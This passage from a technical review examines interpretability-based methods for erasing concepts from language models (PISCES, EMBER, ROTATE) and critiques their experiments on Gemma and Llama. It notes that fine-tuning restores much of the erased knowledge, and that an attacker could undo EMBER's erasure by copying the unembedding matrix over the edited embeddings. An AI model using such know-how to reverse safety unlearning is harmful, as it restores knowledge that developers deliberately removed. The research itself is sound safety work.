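PISCES selects neurons without accounting for the activation's sign. It would edit a gated neuron with a response of 0.3 but skip the equivalent neuron with flipped read and write vectors, whose response is −0.3.

The paper's formulas treat encoding and decoding as plain matrix multiplications, without the SAE's biases or nonlinearity. As the example with two overlapping features showed, decoding the responses may therefore not return the original vector, even without an edit. The error could be much larger with a full-sized dictionary. If the 16,384 features were random unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions, and each encoder direction equalled its decoder direction, the decoded vector would be about seven times too long (16,384 / 2,304 ≈ 7.1). Trained features will behave differently, but the formulas don't guarantee the right length.

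The formulas also don't add back whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the reconstruction errors as small, but they limited the number of edited neurons because the errors add up. A cleaner test would change only the feature's own part of the vector:

w_new = w_out,i − (m_f,i + μM_f) d_f

where d_f is the feature's decoder direction. The rest of the write vector would then stay exactly as it was.

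### Eleven concepts in two models

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B: Harry Potter, Ancient Rome, the culture of Greece, the Republic of Ireland, baseball, golf, guns, gambling, cannabis, pornography and uranium. For each concept, the edited model answered 50 open-ended questions, and another language model graded the answers. The edited model also answered questions on similar domains, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter, and took MMLU.

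In the last test, relearning, the researchers fine-tuned the edited model on text about the concept, after filtering out sentences that might contain answers to the test questions. If the model's answers improve anyway, the edit probably hid some of the knowledge rather than removing it.

The experiments compared PISCES with four other methods. MEMIT and AlphaEdit rewrite individual facts in the parameters, ELM trains a low-rank addition to the weights, and RMU fine-tunes the model to disrupt its internal representations of the concept. For each concept, each method's setting was chosen from 100 options using separate validation questions. For PISCES, these options combined ten values of τ from 0.2 to 0.95 with ten values of μ from 4 to 50.

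The table gives scores as percentages of the unedited model's score, with 95% confidence intervals. An ideal method would score 0 in the first and last columns and 100 in the other two.

| Model and method | Concept | Similar domains | MMLU | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MEMIT | 16.1 ± 4.5 | 38.0 ± 4.9 | 56.9 ± 1.5 | 52.1 ± 15.5 |
| Gemma, AlphaEdit | 24.5 ± 5.5 | 40.1 ± 4.9 | 57.0 ± 1.5 | 79.5 ± 11.5 |
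| Gemma, ELM | 15.0 ± 4.4 | 53.9 ± 5.2 | 89.3 ± 1.7 | 85.4 ± 14.1 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 ± 5.2 | 77.2 ± 5.2 | 92.3 ± 1.7 | 79.4 ± 11.0 |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 ± 4.3 | 84.1 ± 5.0 | 97.2 ± 1.7 | 51.5 ± 11.2 |
| Llama, MEMIT | 24.5 ± 4.7 | 58.7 ± 5.2 | 92.8 ± 1.5 | 100.8 ± 7.8 |
| Llama, AlphaEdit | 73.6 ± 6.3 | 77.2 ± 5.0 | 80.7 ± 1.5 | 102.3 ± 8.9 |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2 ± 4.4 | 71.1 ± 5.1 | 98.2 ± 1.5 | 103.1 ± 10.4 |
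| Llama, RMU | 8.3 ± 2.9 | 86.7 ± 4.8 | 99.3 ± 1.5 | 93.2 ± 7.7 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 ± 2.8 | 87.6 ± 4.7 | 99.4 ± 1.5 | 65.4 ± 6.9 |

PISCES has the lowest concept accuracy on both models, but it beats the next best method by only 0.7 points on Gemma and 0.6 on Llama, far less than the width of the intervals. On Llama, RMU preserves other knowledge just as well. On Gemma, PISCES clearly beats RMU on MMLU, though their intervals for similar domains overlap.

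Relearning gives the strongest result. On Llama, accuracy after relearning was 65.4% with PISCES and at least 93% with every other method. On Gemma, MEMIT scored about the same as PISCES, but it had also wrecked much of the model's other knowledge, so its low score may just reflect general damage. The paper's headline gain in robustness, up to 38 points, comes from a comparison with ELM on Llama, and the gap to the next best method there is 28. (In the conference version, Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the largest gain as 41 points.)

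Even with PISCES, relearning restored more than half of the original accuracy. In the extreme case of golf, Gemma's accuracy fell to 4% of its original level after the edit and returned to 77% after relearning.

### Does erasure work better with better features?

If PISCES works because its features match the concept, features that match more closely should erase the concept more completely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored each feature they had used in Gemma as 1 if its top or bottom fifty tokens expressed the target concept, and 0 otherwise. A concept's average score correlated at −0.72 with the accuracy that remained after the edit (p = 0.01).

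This result depends on two of the eleven concepts, uranium and pornography. Their features all scored 0. For example, one uranium feature covered nuclear topics in general. They also had the highest remaining accuracy, at 37% and 40%. Among the other nine concepts, the correlation is +0.26, which has the wrong sign. The data therefore support the narrower conclusion that PISCES works less well when the SAE has no feature for the concept.

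Good features didn't make erasure last, either. Every feature used for gambling, golf and guns matched its concept and received the top score for clarity. After relearning, accuracy was 27% of the original for gambling, 52% for guns and 77% for golf.

Removing concepts with more edited features tended to lower the MMLU score more (correlation −0.64, p = 0.03). Most of this correlation comes from guns, which had 17 features and an MMLU score of 85%. Without guns, the correlation shrinks to −0.17. Baseball had 13 features but an MMLU score of 99.8%.

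Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the damage comes from accumulated reconstruction errors. But each extra feature also adds a large negative component to several write vectors, which could itself cause damage. Decoding the same neurons' responses without changing them would show how much of the damage comes from reconstruction alone.

### Suppressing a concept and deleting it

An explanation that lists a feature as part of a write vector predicts the effect of deleting that part. PISCES doesn't test this prediction, because deletion would mean setting the response to zero (μ = 0) and the smallest μ in the experiments was 4.

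One reason to avoid zero comes from *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), which tried to remove knowledge of biology relevant to weapons from Gemma-2-2B by changing SAE feature activations while the model ran, without changing its weights. Setting the activations to zero was ineffective, and only negative values worked.

Suppose five neurons each have a response of 0.3 to a feature, another 180 each have a response of 0.15, and all 185 have an activation of 1 on text about the concept. Together they add 5 × 0.3 + 180 × 0.15 = 28.5 to the feature's input. With τ = 0.7, PISCES selects only the first five, which contribute 1.5 of that total.

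| Edit to the five neurons | Their contribution | Contribution of the other 180 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Deletion (μ = 0) | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| Suppression (μ = 18) | −27 | 27 | 0 |

Deleting the feature from the five neurons leaves 95% of the total. Suppressing it strongly in those neurons brings the total to zero, even though the 180 neurons that supplied most of it are unchanged. Successful erasure therefore shows that a direction affects the model's output about a concept and that the edited neurons are active on text about it, but not that those neurons stored most of the knowledge.

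In some answers, the edited models seem unable to produce certain words. Asked which word the US industry uses for legal gambling, the edited Gemma answered with a sentence about "legal grabbing". Asked about the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, it wrote about "raw (unprocessed) cannibal". PISCES makes this likely because it selects features whose decoder directions raise or lower the scores of the concept's tokens. Pushing the residual stream along those directions then lowers the tokens' scores directly. A useful control would apply equally strong edits along the tokens' own unembedding directions, without an SAE. If this worked as well, the SAE features would have added little.

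A second control would use the same features but different neurons. This matters because Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that the best possible edits at random places in a model could be as effective as training the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the behaviour.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), an earlier study of factual knowledge, reached a similar result using causal tracing. This method corrupts the model's input, then restores internal activations one place at a time to see which of them bring back the right answer. How well researchers could edit a fact at a given place was essentially unrelated to whether tracing had found the fact there.

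These results are weaker evidence against PISCES than they would be against a method that optimises every edited number, because the SAE fixes the direction of each edit and the ranking of the neurons. Once the features are chosen, only τ and μ are left to tune. A poorly chosen direction would also be unlikely to remove over 85% of the answers about a concept while leaving 84% to 88% of those about similar concepts, which is good evidence that the features are specific to their concepts. The evidence for the claim about the neurons is weaker, because none of the four rival methods makes the same edit in randomly chosen neurons.

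Barez and colleagues, whose survey shares two authors with the PISCES paper, describe the result more strongly. They write that PISCES reduces accuracy to "near-chance levels", although open-ended questions have no obvious chance level. In a toy example about bomb-making, they say that the edited MLP's output "no longer contains features associated with bomb making", but the output still contains the feature, with a negative sign. They also warn that a feature with a coherent interpretation may not be one the model uses.

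### Multiple-choice questions and edited embeddings

Multiple-choice questions do have a chance level, and they test whether a model can recognise an answer it may be unable to produce. In June 2026, Suslik, Shafran and Geva used them in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* to test PISCES on eight of the eleven concepts. Suslik and Geva had also worked on PISCES.

*Explaining the Weights of Individual Neurons with Sparse Autoencoders* introduces EMBER, which edits the model's embedding table. EMBER collects the tokens in 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones. It writes their embeddings as sums of directions from a shared set of 100 in Gemma, or 200 in Llama, and allows each direction to apply to only 1% of the tokens. It then selects the directions that belong mainly to the concept's tokens and subtracts a multiple of them from those tokens' embeddings. Each edit changes the embeddings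 of fewer than 200 tokens.

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions. Suslik and colleagues chose the settings using multiple-choice questions, except in the last row, where they used open-ended questions, as the original PISCES study did.

| | Gemma, open-ended | Gemma, multiple choice | Llama, open-ended | Llama, multiple choice |
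|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 62.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 86.2 |
| RMU | 8.2 | 43.2 | 4.8 | 25.2 |
| EMBER | 25.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 50.5 |
| PISCES | 6.5 | 60.5 | 5.3 | 51.5 |
| PISCES and EMBER | 5.8 | 37.0 | 8.5 | 33.5 |
| PISCES, open-ended settings | 14.0 | 66.8 | 11.0 | 76.0 |

With the open-ended settings, PISCES removed most of the models' correct open-ended answers, but the models kept about 85% of their above-chance accuracy on multiple choice. Stronger settings lowered multiple-choice accuracy further but did more harm elsewhere. In Gemma, open-ended accuracy on similar domains fell from 81% before any edit to 60% with the open-ended settings and 42% with the stronger ones. Suslik and colleagues describe PISCES as a method for suppressing what the model generates, so they left it out of their main comparison.

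The surviving knowledge could be in the attention layers, the embeddings, or the neurons' read and gate vectors, none of which PISCES edits. The read weights may matter more than the write weights. Suslik and colleagues also tested a method that finds groups of neurons by factorising their activations, then removes the concept's directions from both the read and the write weights. Editing only the read weights tended to erase more than editing only the write weights.

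They argue that the embeddings themselves hold part of the knowledge. Adding EMBER to PISCES lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 23.5 points in Gemma and 18 in Llama. EMBER also made other methods more resistant to relearning. Across 18 concepts in Llama, adding EMBER to RMU lowered multiple-choice accuracy after relearning from 70% to 47%.

A further control, which PISCES lacked, added random noise to the same tokens' embeddings. Across the 18 concepts, Llama's multiple-choice accuracy was 77% with noise and 46% with EMBER, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit.

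But a model could also fail these questions because it no longer recognises the words in them. After EMBER and the factorisation method erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still describe Prince Harry, but when asked for the main character in Harry Potter, it output a request for more context. Later layers might still hold the facts but not receive the input that retrieves them.

In Gemma, even the original embeddings remain in the model, because EMBER edits the embedding matrix but not the unembedding matrix, which started out identical to it. Suslik and colleagues point out that an attacker could undo the erasure by copying the unembedding matrix over the edited embedding matrix.

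They also tried SAEs in place of their factorisation. They first applied an existing SAE, trained on activations from early in Gemma's residual stream, to the embeddings. It explained 74% of the embeddings' variance but had usable features for only four of eight concepts. For Harry Potter, it had features for themes such as magic and witchcraft, whereas the factorisation had found a direction shared by *Hogwarts*, *Dumbledore* and *Voldemort*.

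Training new SAEs on the embedding table, with about 15 tokens per feature, produced features for all eight concepts in Gemma and seven in Llama. But erasure remained much weaker than with EMBER. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines erasure, preserved knowledge and fluency, these SAEs scored 0.41 in Gemma and 0.25 in Llama, while EMBER scored 0.72 and 0.79. A dictionary four times as large didn't help in Llama.

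Suslik and colleagues attribute the gap to the small, fixed number of embeddings, which gives an SAE too little variety to learn from. But the comparison favours EMBER because it fits new directions to each concept's vocabulary, while each SAE had to cover the whole embedding table with a single dictionary.

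## Splitting a neuron's weights by vocabulary

EMBER fits its directions to one concept at a time. ROTATE (Rotation-Optimized Token Alignment in weighT spacE), which Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva published in April 2026, fits new directions to each weight vector. It finds these directions, called vocabulary channels, using the unembedding matrix instead of an SAE and without any text. Avrahamy and colleagues report that the channels describe neurons better than SAE features do.

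### Kurtosis

ROTATE builds on the vocabulary projection of Geva and colleagues, z = wU, where w is a weight vector and U is the unembedding matrix. Gemma-2-2B has 256,000 tokens, so each vector gets 256,000 scores. ROTATE looks for directions that give nearly every token a score close to average and a few tokens an extreme one. Kurtosis measures this:

K = mean of ((z_t − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The fourth power lets extreme scores dominate, and subtracting 3 sets the value for a bell curve to zero. If a share p of the tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, the formula gives K = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6:

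| Share of tokens with score 1 | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 50% | −2 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 95 |
| 0.1% | 995 |

Mixing concepts lowers kurtosis. If a vector's scores are the sum of n independent sets of scores, each with the same spread and kurtosis K, the sum has kurtosis K/n. A mixture of ten concepts that each have a kurtosis of 95 would therefore have a kurtosis of 9.5. Searching for higher kurtosis should then lead from the mixture towards one of its concepts. Independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, relies on the same idea.

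Skewness uses the third power instead of the fourth, so its sign shows whether a direction promotes or suppresses its few tokens. Neither skewness nor kurtosis depends on what the tokens mean. Ten synonyms and ten unrelated tokens with the same scores have the same kurtosis, so ROTATE relies on related tokens having similar columns in U.

### Do single-concept neurons have high kurtosis?

The best evidence predates ROTATE and comes from Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024). *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, to find neurons that fire on the same text in all five. In one medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed the paper's threshold. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, and in later layers almost all of them had a distinctive vocabulary projection. Of two examples with high kurtosis,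 one promotes the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, and the other suppresses tokens that contain an opening bracket.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to different model families with up to 30 billion parameters. The average kurtosis of the shared neurons rose with model size, while that of all other neurons stayed near zero. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power 0.5 to 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many shared ones. A single vocabulary projection therefore explains most neurons in a large model badly.

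This result can't confirm that high kurtosis means a single concept, because Dravid and colleagues use kurtosis to measure selectivity. They note that researchers have no agreed way to define a single-concept neuron in practice. In one independent example, a shared neuron that responds to JavaScript picked out JavaScript functions from code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98 (1 is perfect), while an unshared neuron that also fires on JavaScript scored 0.09.

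Avrahamy and colleagues test the link on "concept vectors", which are write vectors that *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) matched to concrete concepts. This evidence is partly circular, because Hong and colleagues found the vectors through their vocabulary projections, and a vector whose top tokens share an obvious theme is more likely to have concentrated scores. Removing the vectors did remove knowledge of the concepts, so the model uses them, but they could also hold other concepts.

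High kurtosis does at least arise from training. In OLMo-2-7B, the median kurtosis of write vectors was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training, most in the middle and final layers. *DV-Lens* (2026) derives directions from a model's parameters and averages them over a concept. In eight models, these directions similarly had higher kurtosis than matched random directions, by 2.55 on average. Even so, some of the resulting word lists were mostly fragments.

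### How ROTATE finds a channel

ROTATE starts from the weight vector w and a random vector h, and computes the mirror image of w in the plane perpendicular to h:

v = w − 2 (h · w)/‖h‖² h

Mathematicians call this a Householder reflection. For example, let w = (3, 4) and h = (−2, 4). Then h · w = 10 and ‖h‖² = 20, so v = (3, 4) − (−2, 4) = (5, 0). The reflection changes the direction of w but keeps its length of 5.

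Although named for rotation, the method uses a single reflection, which doesn't limit the search. For any vector v of the same length as w, choosing h = w − v reflects w onto v, so one reflection can reach every direction. Avrahamy and colleagues also tried combining two reflections, which makes a true rotation, and got practically identical results.

The search then adjusts h by gradient descent, for up to 3,000 steps, to minimise

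L = −λ log(1 + K(ẑ)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

where ẑ holds the token scores of v after masking. The first term rewards high kurtosis. The second keeps v from straying too far from the neuron's own weights, and λ sets the balance. With λ = 0.3, raising the kurtosis from 10 to 100 lowers the first term by 0.67. The search will therefore give up as much as 0.67 of cosine similarity for that gain.

After finding a channel, ROTATE masks the tokens responsible for it by setting to zero every token score more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean (four, in the best configuration). The next search starts again from the full w but must reach high kurtosis through other tokens. ROTATE repeats this until the kurtosis drops below a threshold, up to a maximum of 50 times per vector. From the start, it also masks known "glitch tokens", which rarely appeared in the model's training data and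 have extreme vectors, so a single one can produce very high kurtosis.

Without masking, twenty searches on the same vector kept finding nearly the same direction. Subtracting each channel from w before the next search, as is often done in independent component analysis, gave a less accurate reconstruction than masking did.

Avrahamy and colleagues report that processing one layer of Gemma-2-2B takes 3.8 hours on one H100 graphics processor. They also report eleven minutes per repetition for 5,000 neurons, which implies about 17 hours for 50 repetitions on the full layer. Either way, the method takes little compute compared with collecting activations and training an SAE on them.

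Before Gemma-2 multiplies the residual stream by U, it rescales each coordinate by a learned constant. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) points out that a correct projection has to include this step. In the Gemma-2 model it studied, the constants ranged from about −0.1 to 82.5. Avrahamy and colleagues write the projection as wU. If their code doesn't build the constants into U, its token scores differ from the ones the model would compute, which could change the word lists.

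### Neuron 9005

The most detailed example is neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, the instruction-tuned version of the model. This neuron, mentioned at the start, fires positively on minus signs and negatively on "it wasn't until 1817". ROTATE splits its gate, read and write vectors separately.

| | Code with comparison and minus signs | "it wasn't until 1817" |
|---|---|---|
| Gate channel that responds | *negative, Negative* | *until, Until* |
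| Read channel that responds | *negative, positive* | *until, Until* |
| Dot product with the read vector | +1.76 | −2.25 |
| Activation | +2.76 | −4.53 |
| Tokens the neuron promotes | *negative, positive*; closing brackets in code; dashes | *wasn't, didn't*; *until, hasta, jusqu*; *wait, waiting* |

The gate opens on both texts, but for different reasons. The read vector has a positive dot product with the code and a negative one with the sentence, where its *until* channel points strongly away from the input. The neuron therefore adds its write vector on the code and subtracts it on the sentence.

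The write vector's channels differ in skewness. The *negative, positive* channel has a skewness of +4.6, so adding the write vector promotes its words. The *wasn't* channel has a skewness of −4.1, so adding the vector suppresses its words and subtracting the vector promotes them. A list of the write vector's top tokens would miss this second group. The same weights seem to serve two sensible functions, one of which could be helping to complete phrases like "it wasn't until".

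The example explains the sign of the activation better than its size. The gate values listed for the two channels are 2.16 and 4.41. Multiplying them by the read dot products would give activations of 3.80 and −9.92 instead of 2.76 and −4.53. The listed values are probably the responses of individual channels, which other parts of the gate vector partly cancel.

Some neurons are less tidy. The riding neuron in the same layer also has a channel for *platform* in its gate vector and one for the word fragment "gl" in its read vector. In a layer-18 neuron of Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the three vectors have closely related channels. The gate and read vectors both have a channel for instructions, and the write vector has channels for *follow*, *orders* and *obedience*.

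### How close channels lie to the original vector

The loss rewards every channel for pointing along w, which conflicts with the aim of making the channels separate parts. Avrahamy and colleagues report that newly found channels have a cosine above 0.9 with w within about ten repetitions. Two such channels would each lie within 26 degrees of w and therefore within 52 degrees of each other, so their cosine would be at least 0.62. Projecting one of them out of w would remove at least 62% of the other.

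The paper's own measurements rule this out. Its orthogonality score, computed while tuning the method, is 1 minus the average absolute cosine between pairs of channels. The best configuration scored 0.78, so the average absolute cosine was 0.22. The sum of n unit-length channels with that average has a squared length of at most n + 0.22n(n − 1). The sum's component along w is n times the channels' average cosine with w, and it can't be longer than the sum itself. For 50 channels, this limits their average cosine with w to 0.49. The 0.9 figure more likely describes the running reconstruction from all the channels found so far, which another graph in the paper compares with w.

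A cosine of 0.49 leaves room for separate ablation, but it may also come too easily. The search can take any direction with high kurtosis, related to the neuron or not, and mix in enough of w to satisfy the second term of the loss. To see what would follow, suppose every channel has the form

v_i = c ŵ + √(1 − c²) d_i

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1, and the readable directions d_i are perpendicular to w and to each other. Any two channels then have a cosine of c², so the orthogonality score is 1 − c². Averaging n channels and dividing by c gives back ŵ with an error of length √((1 − c²)/(nc²)), because the unrelated directions mostly average out. The table compares this with the reported explained norm (1 minus the relative length of the error) for the three values of λ that Avrahamy and colleagues tried, assuming 50 channels.

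| λ | Orthogonality score | Reported explained norm | Explained norm with unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The match may be a coincidence, and it depends on how the code combines overlapping channels. The paper's formula adds their separate projections, which would count the shared part of w many times. Either way, good reconstruction isn't evidence that the readable part of a channel comes from the neuron.

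The tokens raise the same doubt. In a sample of gate vectors, the channels' top tokens had a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000 in the projection of the whole vector, and 97% ranked below 200th. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that ROTATE finds tokens that plain projection misses. But randomly chosen tokens would have a median rank of about 128,000, so these tokens could also be unrelated to the vector. Channels that suppress tokens complicate this comparison, since their tokens could rank near the bottom. Running ROTATE on random vectors would show how many readable channels it finds when there is nothing to explain.

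Repeated runs of ROTATE find the same channels. Avrahamy and colleagues ran it four times on 50 gate vectors and paired up the channels from different runs. The pairs had an average cosine of 0.9 and shared most of their top tokens. If they shared only a piece of w, their cosine would be about 0.22, so the readable parts must reappear too. ROTATE looks much more consistent than large SAEs, in which 30% of features reappeared.

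This test is easier to pass than it seems, however, because a random h in 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to w, so the first reflection leaves w almost unchanged, with an average cosine of 0.999. All four runs therefore start from practically the same vector, although they move away from it along different paths. The stable channels could also be a property of the unembedding matrix. Comparing the channels of different neurons would show whether the same ones appear in all of them.

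### Removing one channel at a time

Avrahamy and colleagues ran their ablation test on each gate vector's top 1,000 texts. Removing the channel with the largest dot product with the input brought the response close to zero, while removing a different channel barely changed it.

Channels of the form v_i above could also produce this pattern. With c² = 0.22, removing a channel leaves 78% of the response if its readable direction is absent from the input, and none if that direction is 1.9 times as strong in the input as ŵ. Sorting the texts by their strongest channel, a weakness discussed earlier, makes the second case more likely.

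On the write side, they inserted the vector into the prompt that makes the model repeat words and counted how often the channel's top fifty tokens appeared in the output. For neuron 9005, removing the *wasn't* channel cut the share of such words from about 18% to 2%. Across both models, removing a channel reduced its own tokens by 87% to 90% on average. Removing a different channel increased them by 14% to 24% on average, with a standard deviation of 55 to 60 percentage points. Removing a channel therefore mostly reduces its own tokens, but it often changes another channel's tokens by half or more.

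The paper gives two formulas for the removal:

w − (w · v)/‖w‖² v and w − (w · v) v

A reflected vector is as long as w, so the first formula is a correct projection. The second is correct only if v has length 1. Gemma's write vectors have lengths between about 0.5 and 2, so applying the second formula to an unscaled channel would remove between a quarter and four times the right amount. At four times, the channel's sign would flip, which would suppress its tokens more than deletion does. The two formulas agree if the code first rescales v to length 1.

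### Channels against SAE features

To compare the channels with SAE features, Avrahamy and colleagues adapted the method Gur-Arieh and colleagues use in PISCES to split weight vectors. They used public SAEs trained on the residual stream, took the 15 features with the largest dot products with each gate vector, and tested them in the same way as the channels. The tests covered layers 4 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B.

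| | What the score measures | Chance | SAE features | ROTATE channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Share of parts whose description matches text that raises the neuron's activation | 20–25% | 33–49% | 46–71% |
| Completeness | Share of strongly activating texts for which a judge picks the right part out of five | 20% | 36–49% | 49–60% |

The test with 40 matching and 40 neutral sentences measures faithfulness. Channels borrowed from other neurons passed it 20% to 25% of the time, more than the 5% that might be expected of a useless description at a 5% significance threshold. Most neurons probably respond at least slightly differently to any two topics. Measured from this baseline, the channels' lead over SAE features is substantial. It is also the best evidence that channels belong to their neurons and are not just common directions in the vocabulary.

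Both scores leave much unexplained. In Gemma, more than half of the channels failed the faithfulness test. The 71% figure comes from layer 18 of Llama.

The most serious of the comparison's several weaknesses is how it chooses SAE features. It takes the 15 with the largest dot products, but many of these may describe the same part of the gate vector, since the procedure does nothing to prevent overlap. ROTATE had this problem until it masked the tokens it had already found. A sparse search for features that together reconstruct the vector would be a stronger baseline.

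ROTATE also gets up to 50 channels per vector. This helps with completeness, because the best match among 50 candidates is usually closer than the best among 15. It doesn't obviously help with faithfulness, which averages over the parts and would fall if the later channels were worse.

It isn't clear whether the researchers used the SAE's encoder or decoder directions. The main text describes encoder directions, but the appendix describes the SAE's output matrix, which holds the decoder directions. This choice can change which features rank highest.

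The location of the SAEs is easier to defend, since gate vectors read from the residual stream and its features are a natural choice for them. But the gate reads the stream partway through the layer, after attention and a normalisation, so an SAE trained at a slightly different point may miss what attention has just added. The SAEs also had to reconstruct all activations with one dictionary, whereas ROTATE fits its directions to each neuron it is tested on.

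ROTATE finds channels without using text, but its descriptions do use text. The language model that writes them is given a channel's top fifty tokens and up to five texts on which the channel is highly active. Some of the success in predicting activating text may therefore come from these examples. They can't be the whole explanation, because a simpler baseline went through the same description process and scored only 10% for faithfulness and 4% for completeness. This baseline splits the plain vocabulary projection into successive groups of fifty tokens. Scores so far below the 20% expected from guessing suggest that its descriptions misled the judge. Describing both channels and SAE features from tokens alone would show how much the texts contribute.

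Avrahamy and colleagues chose the four layers because they align well with the vocabulary. In the five other layers they tried, ROTATE's completeness was between 36% and 44%, about what SAE features achieved in the chosen layers. Faithfulness held up better, at 43% to 50%. The results for the other layers don't include SAE features, so it's unclear whether ROTATE also outperforms SAE features in those layers.

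### Against descriptions drawn from activating text

ROTATE's channels can also be combined to describe a whole neuron. A language model summarizes 25 gate channels and a selection of read channels in at most fifty words, once for positive activations and once for negative ones. For 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, a second model compared these descriptions with two alternatives and judged which better explained a given activating text. Human annotators agreed with the second model about as often as with each other.

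One competing method, MaxAct++, generates candidate descriptions from the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and keeps those that best predict its activations. ROTATE won 63% to 69% of comparisons with MaxAct++ on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation. The other competing method combines the neuron's plain vocabulary projection with twenty of the texts that activate it most strongly, and it nearly tied with ROTATE on the top 100 texts.

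The judge's instructions favour descriptions that list many themes, because a description should win if one theme fits the text and must not be penalised for the others. One neuron fires on the word "the" in a sentence about a cruise ship's dining room. ROTATE's winning description names the word "the", but also workplace interactions, code overrides, authentication, geographical locations and possibly female names. MaxAct++'s was "proper nouns; context indicating inquiry or explanation". ROTATE's description is better for this text, but someone who used it to predict when the neuron fires would expect the neuron to fire far too often. A fair test would also include texts that don't activate the neuron.

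The comparison also didn't always use the strongest version of plain projection. For negative activations, a version without the token lists won 62% of the preliminary comparisons, while the version that Avrahamy and colleagues chose won 47%. They chose it because it had more information.

### What a vocabulary projection misses

A neuron with low kurtosis can still have a simple explanation. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that promotes tokens beginning with a space and suppresses those that don't. One short sentence explains it completely, but it affects nearly the whole vocabulary, so searching for a few extreme tokens is the wrong way to find that explanation. The same is true of the token frequency neurons described in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which raise or lower every token's score in proportion to the logarithm of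 its frequency.

Other neurons have almost no direct effect on token scores. The best-studied are entropy neurons, which control how confident the model's prediction is. In the smallest GPT-2, the unembedding matrix gives almost no weight to about a dozen of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, and entropy neurons write almost entirely into these. Their output makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final layer normalisation divides it by a larger number, which shrinks all the token scores together.

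For example, if two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, the first is e², or 7.4, times as likely as the second. Halving both scores reduces the ratio to e, or 2.7, without changing which token is more likely. Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this mechanism by replacing a neuron's activation with its average. When they held the normalisation constant, entropy neurons lost much of their effect on the model's loss, but randomly chosen neurons did not. The researchers found entropy neurons in several model families, including Gemma and a seven-billion-parameter Llama model.

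ROTATE might not flag such a neuron. Kurtosis divides the scores by their standard deviation, so making every score a thousand times smaller doesn't change the kurtosis. The search could therefore return a readable list of tokens for a vector that barely affects any of them. Checking the size of the scores as well as the shape of their distribution would catch this.

Some neurons act through other parts of the model, and a list of words can't express what they do. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the first layers of GPT-2 that fire according to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is. They also found neurons that switch off attention heads. A head has to distribute its attention over the available positions, and attending to the first token usually adds very little to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 4 switches off a head in the next layer by pushing its attention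 towards that first token.

Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that such neurons are outside ROTATE's scope. An SAE doesn't have this limit because it learns from activations, which also carry information about position and confidence. A residual-stream feature for position could explain a positional neuron's read vector even if that vector's vocabulary projection were meaningless.

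## Splitting whole weight matrices instead of single neurons

ROTATE and the SAE methods split the weight vectors of one neuron at a time. Single neurons may be the wrong place to start if a model uses many neurons together for one job. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network in which neurons scattered over several layers store the fact that the sky is blue. Each of these neurons would hold a fragment of it and fragments of many other facts, so even a correct description of every neuron wouldn't show where the network keeps the fact.

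Training can produce this arrangement, at least in a toy network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) analyses a network with 50 neurons trained to compute 100 functions, y_i = x_i + ReLU(x_i), one for each input. The trained network spreads each function over several neurons and uses each neuron for several functions. If it used one neuron per function, it would get only 50 of them right. A natural description of this network has one part for each of the 100 functions, so it can't be a list of the 50 neurons.

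### The neuron list as a decomposition

Let W_in be the matrix whose rows are the read vectors of a layer's neurons. Listing the neurons amounts to writing this matrix as a sum:

W_in = Σ_i e_i w_iᵀ

Here w_i is the read vector of neuron i, and e_i is a column of zeros with a single 1 in position i. Each term is a matrix with w_i in row i and zeros elsewhere. Applied to an input x, it computes the dot product w_i · x and sends the result only to neuron i. Each term has rank one because it is the product of one column and one row.

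Parameter decomposition allows other rank-one terms, called components:

W_in = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

The vector v_c determines what component c reads, and u_c determines how strongly it feeds each neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons with the read vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). The neuron list has one term for each. But the matrix is also the sum of these two components:

- u = (1, 1) and v = (3, 0), which reads only the first coordinate and feeds both neurons equally
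- u = (1, −1) and v = (0, 1), which reads only the second coordinate, raising one neuron's input and lowering the other's

If the two coordinates stand for two concepts, each neuron mixes them, but each component handles only one.

A decomposition of the matrix also splits the weights of every neuron in it. Row i of the sum is

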